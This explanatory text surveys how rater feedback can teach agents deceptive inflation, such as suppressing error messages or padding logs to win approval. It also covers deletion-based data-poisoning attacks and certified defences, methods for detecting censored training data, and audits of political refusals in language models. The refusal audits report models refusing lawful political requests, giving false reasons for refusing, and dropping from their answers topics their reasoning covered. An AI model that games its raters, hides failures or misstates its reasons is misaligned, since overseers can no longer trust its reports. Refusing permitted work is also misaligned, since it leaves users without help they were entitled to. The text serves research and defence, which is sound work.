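The rater's feedback teaches the agent to write long logs that nobody wants when the rater's trust is below 30%, and to do nothing when it is above. No level of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because skipping the work produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

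### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for each attempt. The overestimation error is the amount by which its believed value exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the other is positive. Averaged over everything a policy does,

believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

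A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its believed value are both higher than a reference policy's. Suppressing error messages in the first example raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. With the suspicious rater, the long log cuts the underestimation error from 2.25 to 0 but lowers the true value by 0.5.

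Their main theorem concerns two policies, one truly best and one with the highest believed value, in cases where neither is the best by the other's standard. The second policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above because the second policy has a higher believed value and a lower true value than the first, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. The proof requires that the same events always produce the same observations and that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

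The theorem does not guarantee a loss or give its size, since the policy that looks best is sometimes the best. "Deceptive" does not imply intent here, because the definition refers only to what a policy does and what the rater concludes.

Making raters more suspicious does not always help. If the toolkit in the first example installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, which has a value of 1. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure scores stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly has a value of −2.5, which the rater judges correctly, so training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail over stopping.

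Lang and colleagues confirmed most of these predictions in simulations, but they used artificial raters whose beliefs they had set, so the simulations do not measure how often the problem occurs in real chatbots. For evidence from language models, they cite two 2024 studies, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They report that these studies found this kind of deceptive behaviour emerged from training with raters who had only partial observations or limited time.

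### Modelling what the rater sees

If a developer knew how raters interpret each log, it could train the reward model to predict the raters' choices from that interpretation. Whether this recovers the true values depends on the task.

In the library example, the developer can recover the value of a quiet success. A silent log mixes that value with the value of skipping the work, but the developer can work out the value of skipping from other logs that have only one explanation, then subtract it.

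Some ambiguity remains in the toolkit example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. If she thinks they are equally likely, true values of 11 for both lead to the same choices as values of 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for one with errors suppressed. A reward model that learned the second pair would encourage the agent to suppress errors, even though it described the rater's view correctly.

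Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Even unlimited comparisons cannot rule out a change to the values if the change leaves the average for every log the same and could come from assigning rewards to individual states. If no nonzero change meets both conditions, the feedback identifies the true values up to a constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

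The researchers tested the approach in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. Modelling the rater's view produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because the values were still ambiguous. In the fourth, the ambiguity led to the same bad policy as before.

The simulations also gave the reward model the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer knows. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody reading a log of thousands of lines assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them, or letting raters question the system about what happened, which would help only if its answers were reliable.

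### Comparisons that never enter the data

Developers may also leave comparisons out of the training set altogether when raters skip them, call them ties or disagree about them. The effect depends on why each comparison is missing. Random gaps only make the result less precise.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 prefer A. If half of the people who prefer B skip the question, perhaps because they find their choice harder to justify, the data contains 60 votes for A and 20 for B, and A's share rises from 60% to 75%. Under the formula for raters' choices, with β equal to 1, the estimated difference in value between the answers is the logarithm of the odds, so it rises from 0.41 to 1.10.

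Whether raters skip a comparison can also depend on the task. If they skip every answer that is too long to check, the remaining comparisons may be accurate, but the reward model has to extrapolate to long answers. Forcing raters to choose would provide comparisons of long answers, but raters would be judging them after checking only part of the work.

Leaving out ties can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two answers differ only in tone, and 80 of 100 raters call them equal, 15 prefer the friendlier one and 5 prefer the other. Without the ties, the friendlier answer wins 75% of the time, which implies a difference in value of 1.10. A correct answer that beats an incorrect one by 75 votes to 25, with no ties, gets the same 1.10. Training would then reward a friendlier tone as much as correctness. If the developer splits the ties evenly, the friendlier answer wins only 55% of the time,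 and the difference falls to 0.20.

An even split is also an assumption. If the 80 raters who saw no difference would have divided three to one if forced to choose, dropping them would have done no harm. We cannot tell from the recorded votes how those 80 people would have chosen.

Discarding pairs on which raters disagree removes data based on the votes themselves. Suppose a developer asks three raters about each pair and keeps only unanimous results. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, three randomly chosen raters will all choose A 34.3% of the time and all choose B 2.7% of the time. B's share of the results the developer keeps is therefore about 7%.

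The filter removes mistakes if the 30% are careless, but if they want something different from a chatbot, for instance because they belong to another culture, it removes most of the evidence that they exist. A developer that stores the discarded votes can restore B's share to 30%, but cannot tell from those votes alone which explanation is correct.

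## Attackers who delete training data

Someone with access to training data might delete records to mislead the model, unlike a developer who discards split votes. A website's owner can take down selected pages before a crawler arrives. Someone who controls a sensor or a log can drop some of the readings, and a group of users can coordinate requests to remove their records. Research on attacks against training data, known as data poisoning, has mostly concerned inserted or altered records, but *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists deletion as a separate threat.

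Deleting training data leaves no fake records to find, because everything that remains may be genuine. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, point out that deletion therefore defeats data sanitation, the practice of searching a training set for suspicious records. In their experiments, deleting a small number of records changed a model's answer in one chosen case but barely affected its overall accuracy, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack either.

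Some results depend on very few records. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by asking users to vote between two answers. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that dropping 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first. An honest operator can use their method to check a ranking. It estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, drops the most influential votes and recomputes the ranking. On a personal computer, this took less than three minutes for about 50,000 votes. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but it reports one only after confirming that the ranking changes. The operator can then examine the votes responsible.

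### Coordinated removal requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers are developing machine unlearning methods to remove a record's influence from a trained model. They often test these methods by deleting records at random, but real requests will not be random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) studies the worst case, in which the people making requests want to raise the model's error as much as possible.

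In their simplified model, the population consists of groups, and everyone in a group has the same correct label. The learner memorises the label of every group in its data and guesses for any group it has not seen. An attacker who deletes only some of a group's records therefore has no effect, but one who deletes all of them makes the learner wrong about that group half the time.

Suppose two equally common groups have about N/2 records each, and requesters can delete N/2 records. Chance makes each group slightly larger or smaller than N/2. Requesters who coordinate can count the records and target the smaller group, which they can erase completely about three-quarters of the time. Requesters who decide separately can only guess which group is smaller, and they succeed half the time. Each success raises the model's error by 25 percentage points, so the average increase is 18.75 points with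 coordination and 12.5 without. Coordination can therefore do at least 1.5 times as much damage, and Cianfarani and Cohen leave open whether the ratio can be higher.

Such requests may also come from people exercising a legal right, or from users withholding data as a protest, which researchers call a data strike. A developer can't refuse valid requests, but it can check that each one refers to a record it holds. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines how attackers could damage a model when the developer doesn't make this check. A developer can also track how many records of each group remain, since in this model the damage occurs only when a group disappears.

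### An adversary who chooses what to replace

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced a standard model of a powerful attacker. The attacker sees all the training examples and knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the learning algorithm. The attacker then removes any examples they choose and replaces them with anything they like. The noise rate η is the average share of examples they can replace.

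Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η. For example, suppose η is 5%, and 10% of a company's emails are copies of one message, which is either spam or legitimate. The adversary replaces half of these copies with copies bearing the opposite label. The labels are then evenly split whichever one is correct, and if the learner picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 10% of all emails.

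*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that this limit applies only to learners that always give the same answer to the same input. A learner that flips a coin for each copy of the message is wrong on only 5% of emails. In general, randomizing answers lowers the best guaranteed error to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed.

If the adversary can only delete examples and the original labels are all correct, he can't create an even split. A learner that picks a rule consistent with every remaining email can be wrong only about the kinds of email he deleted. With enough data, its error is at most about η, half the limit when the adversary can replace examples.

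Choosing which genuine examples disappear can still give an attacker a great advantage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares nasty noise with an older model, malicious noise. In both, the adversary can insert any examples he likes, but under malicious noise chance decides which genuine examples he replaces. If an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise whatever the distribution of inputs, another can learn under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with somewhat more error. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, however, efficient algorithms designed for one known distribution can solve some problems with malicious noise at some rate, but can't reach even 51% accuracy on them with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The proof builds these problems from cryptographic tools, so it does not establish that ordinary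 learning tasks are this vulnerable.

### An adversary who can only remove

Robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data, has a counterpart to nasty noise for data without labels. Diakonikolas and Kane call it strong contamination in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). Their later textbook chapter, *Introduction to Robust Statistics* (2023), also defines subtractive contamination, in which the adversary only removes records. He can delete up to a share ε of the population by any rule, so the selection function s must average at least 1 − ε. The censor deleted 400 of the 1,000 posts, so ε was 0.4. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the same model as "selective censoring".

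The adversary may fix a deletion rule in advance (oblivious) or look at the sample before choosing what to delete (adaptive). *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that the adaptive adversary is essentially no stronger, because a learner that can withstand the oblivious one can be modified, with more data, to withstand the adaptive one.

Deletion shifts the average by

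shift = −ε/(1 − ε) × (average of the deleted values − true average)

The adversary does the most damage by deleting values from one end. In a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the top 10% of values lie above 1.28 and average 1.755. Deleting them moves the mean by −(0.1/0.9) × 1.755, or about −0.195, however large the sample is.

Without the bell curve, the shift can be larger. If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, the worst shift is

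σ × √(ε/(1 − ε))

For example, suppose 10% of values are 3 and the rest are −1/3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, as before, but deleting the top 10% lowers the mean by 0.333. The table compares the worst shifts.

| Share deleted | Normal distribution | Any distribution with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.195 | 0.333 |
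| 20% | 0.350 | 0.500 |

When the deleted share ε is small, the worst shift under a normal distribution grows roughly as ε√(2 log(1/ε)), which is nearly proportional to ε. If the only assumption is a bound on the variance, the worst shift grows as √ε, so even rare deletions matter. Reducing the deleted share from 10% to 0.1% shrinks the worst shift about 58-fold in the first case but only about tenfold in the second.

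Removing a single record changes the average a lot only if the data already contained an extreme value. An attacker who can insert a record can move the average by any amount, because the new value can be as large as they like. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* therefore treats deletion as the easier problem in many settings.

### Why no estimator can undo the deletion

Replacing the average with another estimator cannot fully repair the damage. Suppose 90% of values are 0, and the other 10% are either all 3.33 or all −3.33. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases, but the mean is 0.33 in one and −0.33 in the other. If the adversary deletes the non-zero values, the learner sees only zeros in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.33 in one of them, even with unlimited data. The table gives the same figure for the plain average, so no other estimator has a better worst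 case.

*Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves a general version of this. If two populations overlap by at least 1 − ε, the adversary can delete the part of each that the other lacks, so that both produce identical data.

Knowing that the data is normal with standard deviation 1 helps somewhat. Two such distributions with means 0.25 apart overlap by 90%, so deleting 10% of the data can make them look the same, and every estimator must sometimes be wrong by about 0.126. The median achieves this limit, since deleting the top 10% moves it by −0.126, compared with −0.195 for the mean. But this advantage may not carry over to data with many features. In experiments on such data, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) found that no robust estimator beat the plain average under deletion. Many robust methods find and discard outliers, which helps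 little when records are missing.

The learner can do better than these limits only by making further assumptions, such as about the rule the adversary followed. Methods for learning from truncated samples make such assumptions.

### Counting the changes a vote can survive

A defence can instead limit how much each record affects the output. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote on every answer. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record's content, so inserting or deleting one record affects one part and therefore at most one vote. If the assignment depended on a record's place in the list, deleting one record could move many others into different parts.

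Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the number of changes that the answer is certain to survive is

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down

A tie may require subtracting one vote from the lead first. For example, if 50 models classify a road sign and 31 vote "stop" while 12 vote for the runner-up, nine deletions or insertions, in any combination, cannot change the answer. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

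The table shows results on three standard image collections. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
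| 39,209 traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | – |

A model can learn the digits well enough from 50 images, but not the photographs, so splitting the photographs among more models lowers accuracy and eventually weakens the certificate too. Even the best result for photographs protects against changes to only 0.018% of the training set. A single network trained on all 50,000 images usually exceeds 90% accuracy.

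This trade-off may be largely unavoidable. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean records to answer correctly, no method can tolerate more than about N/n changes to a dataset of N records. A vote among such learners comes within a constant factor of that limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training more than one model on each record, in a controlled way.

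*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes partitioning as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. It improves partitioning by calculating how many label changes each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip its vote. On the photographs, a vote among 10 idealised, infinitely wide networks withstood up to 26.5% more label changes than a vote among 1,000. The calculation covers only altered labels, so it gives no guarantee against deletion.

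Some datasets are too sparse to divide into many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items with few labels. When an attacker can alter both labels and links, its method can use only about 10 parts, and hardly any answers have a usable certificate against even one change.

### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and changing an early token affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the voting method to handle this. Its certificates count insertions and deletions of training data, and they distinguish attacks that change the output in any way from attacks that produce a particular harmful output.

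Suppose 100 models vote on the next word of a bank instruction, with 60 votes for "hold", 35 for "review" and 5 for "transfer". An attacker needs to change 13 votes to make "review" win, but 29 to make "transfer" win, because "transfer" must overtake both other words. If only "transfer" is harmful, the answer is much safer than the ordinary certificate indicates.

In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, certificates of this second kind protected an AI agent's calls to software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they could certify that the first eight tokens would not change. The vote also reduced the success rate of actual attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that every model in the vote has to process each request, which adds delay. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The certificates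 cover only the data used in post-training, so they do not protect against deletions from the pretraining text.

### Records that were already missing

A certificate counts changes from the dataset the developer has. Levine and Feizi's theorem holds even if that dataset is incomplete, so a certificate of nine also means that restoring up to nine missing records would not change the answer. It guarantees nothing if more than nine were missing, and the developer can't use it to determine how many were. When a state censors text on a large scale, the number of missing records is likely to be far larger than any certificate covers.

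Suppose a developer collects the 600 posts that the censor left, divides them among 10 models and asks whether more than 40% of posts are critical. The formula spreads the posts roughly evenly, so each model receives about 60, of which about 10 are critical. All 10 models output "no", although the true figure is 50%. Because the vote is unanimous, this wrong answer gets the highest certificate possible with 10 models.

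## How to find out that something is missing

The 600 posts that the censor left look like an ordinary collection from a country where one person in six opposes the tax. Nothing in them contradicts that reading, and the same problem affects any dataset. Let q(x, y) be the share of each kind of record that a learner observes. For any true distribution p that includes every kind of record in the data, the selection function

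s(x, y) = c × q(x, y) / p(x, y)

reproduces q exactly, as long as the constant c is small enough to keep s at or below 1. If half of all posts were critical, the formula gives retention rates of 0.2 for critical posts and 1 for favourable ones, which describes the censor in the example. If only 10% were critical, it gives 1 and 0.56, which describes a censor who deletes 44% of the favourable posts. If 16.7% were critical, nobody deleted anything. An analyst who has only the 600 posts cannot choose among these accounts.

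Some datasets contain signs of missing data, such as gaps in serial numbers, replies to a post that no longer exists, or sales that equal the shop's stock day after day. These signs help only because the analyst knows what complete data would look like. The methods below all use outside knowledge of this kind, and each is only as reliable as that knowledge.

### Comparing a censored source with an uncensored one

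One way to find missing material is to compare the censored source with a second source, as Yang and Roberts did with Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia. The second source must cover the same subjects, have escaped the same removals and otherwise resemble the first. Sources rarely match that well, but a subject that censors have no reason to remove can serve as a control. Suppose a censored site has 2,000 posts about football and 10 about a strike, while an uncensored site has 200 about football and 50 about the strike. The football posts suggest that the censored site is ten times as busy, so it should have about 500 posts about the strike. Either somebody removed most of them or the site's users care much less about strikes, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

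Comparing a censored source with an uncensored one won't reveal a missing subject if neither source mentions it. The uncensored source may have the same gaps, since China's block on Wikipedia drove away contributors, and a person who is afraid to write about a subject on one site may be afraid to write about it anywhere.

### Saving posts before a censor removes them

Researchers don't need a second source if they can compare a site with an earlier copy of itself. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the government could remove the ones it objected to. They could then compare the text of removed posts with the text of posts that stayed online.

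*Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, a summary of a talk on this study and a later one, reports that Chinese sites routinely published criticism of the state, its leaders and their policies. Censors were much more likely to remove posts that could lead to collective action, such as a protest, whether the posts supported or opposed the state. The censor in the tax example, who deletes criticism, is therefore a poor model of censorship on Chinese social media at that time. A system trained on the surviving posts could have learned a lot about people's complaints but little about how they organise. An auditor who looked only for missing criticism might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

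This method depends on saving posts before the censor removes them. Suppose a censor removes each unwanted post at a random moment within 24 hours, and a crawler visits the site every six hours. The crawler will miss about one in eight of the removed posts, and these will be the ones the censor removed fastest. The crawler must also return later to check which posts are gone, and somebody must separate the censor's deletions from the authors' own. If a site reviews text before publication, as Baidu Baike does, the rejected text never appears on the site for the crawler to save.

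### Archives of removed material

Sometimes other people have already saved what a censor removed. China Digital Times, a journalistic organisation, archives articles that the Chinese authorities have suppressed. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) uses 646 topics drawn from this archive, each linked to at least one suppressed article. The largest group, 103 topics, concerned COVID-19 and public health.

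Researchers can also build an archive of removed posts when a platform hides them in one country but leaves them visible elsewhere. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, some of which Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The researchers trained language models to predict which tweets were withheld in each country. The best model scored about 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed removals and false alarms. GPT-4o, which had no training on the archive, was right only 53% of the time, so general knowledge of politics was a poor substitute for examples of withheld tweets.

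An archive can have its own gaps. The researchers who compiled the original list of withheld tweets had released only ID numbers, so Yadav and colleagues had to download the text years later. By then users had deleted some of the tweets, and Twitter's interface did not return others. A list of ID numbers lets researchers count the items they cannot retrieve, but with an archive of articles, nobody knows how many the archivists never saw.

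Archives also tend to record what was removed but not what survived. Censors removed something on each of the 646 topics, but a topic with one suppressed article might have a thousand others still online. Estimating a retention rate requires counts of both the removed and the surviving articles.

### Searching a training set

Anyone can search a public training set. Waight and colleagues searched one to count copies of official Chinese text, but searching for missing text requires a list of what should be there. An auditor could take suppressed articles from an archive, pair each with an article of similar date, length and subject that stayed online, and search for both. If 40% of the surviving articles turned up in the training set and only 5% of the suppressed ones did, suppressed material would clearly be underrepresented.

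The search would not identify who was responsible for the missing articles. A state may have deleted them, their publisher may have blocked the crawler, or the developer's filter may have discarded them. Dodge and colleagues could isolate the effect of C4's filters because they had the corpus with and without the filters applied. A search for exact wording also misses articles that other sites have rewritten.

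For commercial models with secret training data, the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used can show that a text is in the data, but not that it is missing. A model that fails to complete a phrase may still have been trained on it, since models rarely reproduced even the official phrases in recognisable form.

### Checking a small random sample

A small sample can expose a large gap if the analyst knows the outcome for every case in it. Suppose an analyst interviews 100 randomly chosen people about the tax and 50 are critical. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the 16.7% in the censored posts is almost certainly too low. Smaller distortions need larger samples, and telling 50% from 48% would take about 2,400 people. If the analyst has a complete list of records, checks 300 at random and finds all of them in the training set, probably no more than about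 1% of the records are missing.

The sample has to come from the full population. Rechecking a random selection of the 600 surviving posts would confirm the wrong figure, just as testing on the lender's own records produced a reassuring AUC for a model that rejected an entire group. A researcher studying censorship has no access to other people's deleted posts, but can write new posts and see which ones are deleted.

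King, Pan and Roberts (2014) did this in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, a follow-up to their first study. According to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites, wrote 1,200 unique posts, and randomly assigned different types of post to the accounts. Because the researchers had written every post, they could also notice any that a site never published, which a crawler would miss. Random assignment ruled out the possibility that one type of post was removed more often because it was written mainly by people the censors already distrusted.

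This experiment measures the selection function s, but not how many posts of each type citizens write or would write if they were not afraid. It averaged only 12 posts per site, so it also provides little information about any particular site.

### Asking the same question in several languages

An auditor can compare a model's answers in two languages, as Waight and colleagues did, without access to the training data. This is therefore one of the few tests that work on closed commercial models.

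The test can miss a distortion that a model has carried from one language into another. Its result also depends on what the auditor counts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, put the same political requests to four Chinese models in English and Chinese. In Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided the request without refusing it outright, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with only 2% in English. An audit that counted only outright refusals would have made the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

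### When a model says nothing

When a model gives no useful answer about what critics of the tax say, posts may be missing from its training data, the model may have learned to refuse in post-training, or a filter outside the model may have blocked the exchange. A developer can change post-training or a filter fairly easily, but filling a gap in the model's knowledge requires text that may no longer exist.

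The table lists some observations that help to separate missing knowledge from trained refusal.

| Test | If the model never saw the material | If it learned not to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question several times | Vague or invented answers | Sometimes a full answer, sometimes a refusal |
| Ask about a harmless subject that is equally obscure | Similar failures | Normal answers |
| Ask the model to classify requests of this kind | Poor classification | Accurate classification |
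| Ask in a language with less censorship | Better answers | Often still a refusal |

None of these is decisive. A model may have learned little about a dissident and also learned to refuse questions about him, in which case removing the refusal would not produce informative answers.

### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) is the most direct attempt to separate these explanations. The researchers put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2025. The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. The researchers aimed to ask each model every question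 in 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Accuracy differed less consistently. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%. A model that refuses most difficult questions has fewer chances to get them wrong, so accuracy rates need to be read alongside refusal rates.

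Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One model described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A model that had read almost nothing about him could invent an answer like this. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from sparse training data as well as from filtering.

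They then compared refusals in Chinese and English. If gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, a model should refuse more often in Chinese. Every model did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Missing Chinese text may therefore contribute, but it is unlikely to explain most of the refusals. The comparison would be less informative if developers in China had also filtered their English training data.

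The other comparison used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, which people in China can discuss within limits. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and their answers were about as long as the American models' answers. This counts against explanations such as weaker technology or a general reluctance to answer. But by itself it does not count against missing text, because censors delete material about sensitive subjects and leave the rest, so the argument for trained refusal depends on both comparisons.

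ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu regard the timing as suggestive, but the model came from an academic project, which could also explain its low refusal rate.

The researchers acknowledge that their study is observational, so it does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Training data and engineering choices may have contributed. They also note that they did not vary the wording of their questions, and that they sent the questions through a programming interface, while ordinary users of Chinese chatbots may see a whole conversation disappear or even lose their accounts.

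### Suppression without a refusal

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can also compare the two. If a subject appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model was evidently able to discuss it. Qiu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 this way in early 2025 by asking it, in Chinese, to comment on each of their 646 topics.

Only 12 topics produced no answer at all. Four of them returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight returned a blank. For the rest, the researchers calculated

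relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

The score was zero for 72 topics (about 11%), meaning the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none. This happened most often with topics about the legal system, politics and history, and never with those about technology or the environment. An audit that counted only missing answers would have found 12 cases of suppression instead of 84.

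The result is good evidence that something changed between the reasoning and the answer, but weaker evidence that the model knew the facts. The researchers counted words that came from the question, so a model could repeat them in its reasoning without knowing anything about the event. The control group was also small, with only 20 topics unrelated to China. None of them scored zero, but if the true rate of zero scores were 11%, this would still happen about 9% of the time.

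Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared the answer it wrote with R1's own. V3's answer often contained words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" that were missing from R1's. But two models will choose different words for many reasons, and V3 may have restrictions of its own. The method also detects nothing if the reasoning itself avoids the subject. The researchers suspect this may have happened with historical topics, where about a quarter of the prompts showed suppression but the two models' answers were very similar.

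Refusals may also become less useful as a warning sign over time. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, including four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Across those generations, refusals fell while answers that advanced the government's account became more common. Such an answer might describe the photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade. A keyword search for apologies would have recorded this trend as an improvement. The generations also differed in size and, in one case, design, so the study cannot attribute the trend to a deliberate change of method.

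### Models that hold back on foreign leaders

Some models made outside China also avoid criticising certain governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the source of the average refusal rates reported earlier, also gives results for each model. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions, repeating every request five times. For eight of them, the table compares refusals for freer countries with refusals for countries that have restrictive speech laws.

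| Model | Freer countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The gap was specific to requests for critical material. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. They refused more than 90% of requests that involved violence, again with little difference between the groups.

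The reasons that models gave for refusing were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it made all five flyers that the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model behaves as it does.

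Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test of how the country in a request affects refusals. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, peaceful politics, and changed only the names of the places and the government between versions. Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, none of those set in other real countries and 0.3% of those set in fictional places. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in other real countries and 28.5% of those set in fictional places.

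Some requests were for help organising other people, and others were only for help writing something alone. Chinese models refused 60% of the first kind and 33% of the second. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% and 24%. King and colleagues had found that human censors also gave priority to organising when they deleted social media posts. But the models also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, and the human censors had often not deleted that kind of speech.

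Not every result in the study supports a clear division by country of origin. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap in refusal rates between the Chinese models and the other models was 18 percentage points wider for political subjects than for other subjects, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models.

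### Training text, safety training or legal caution

Missing text remains a poor explanation for the American models' refusals, since Gemini 3 Pro fulfilled two of the five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping and refused the other three. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models could distinguish criticism from organising, by asking them to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. The three models that never refused this task correctly classified 95% of the purely critical requests as involving no organising, although their refusals did not follow that distinction.

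The content of training text could still matter. A model that has read many reports of people jailed for insulting Thailand's king may associate such requests with danger. The Board thinks weak associations like this may explain some of the differences, but that later training is more likely to explain the consistent ones.

Legal caution could explain the refusals if developers want their models to respect other countries' speech laws. Many developers tell their users to obey local law, but the refusals do not follow the law closely. Turkey actively enforces its speech restrictions, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer about its president. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about its authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other four free countries. The Board also sent its requests from Australia, where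 the material would have been legal.

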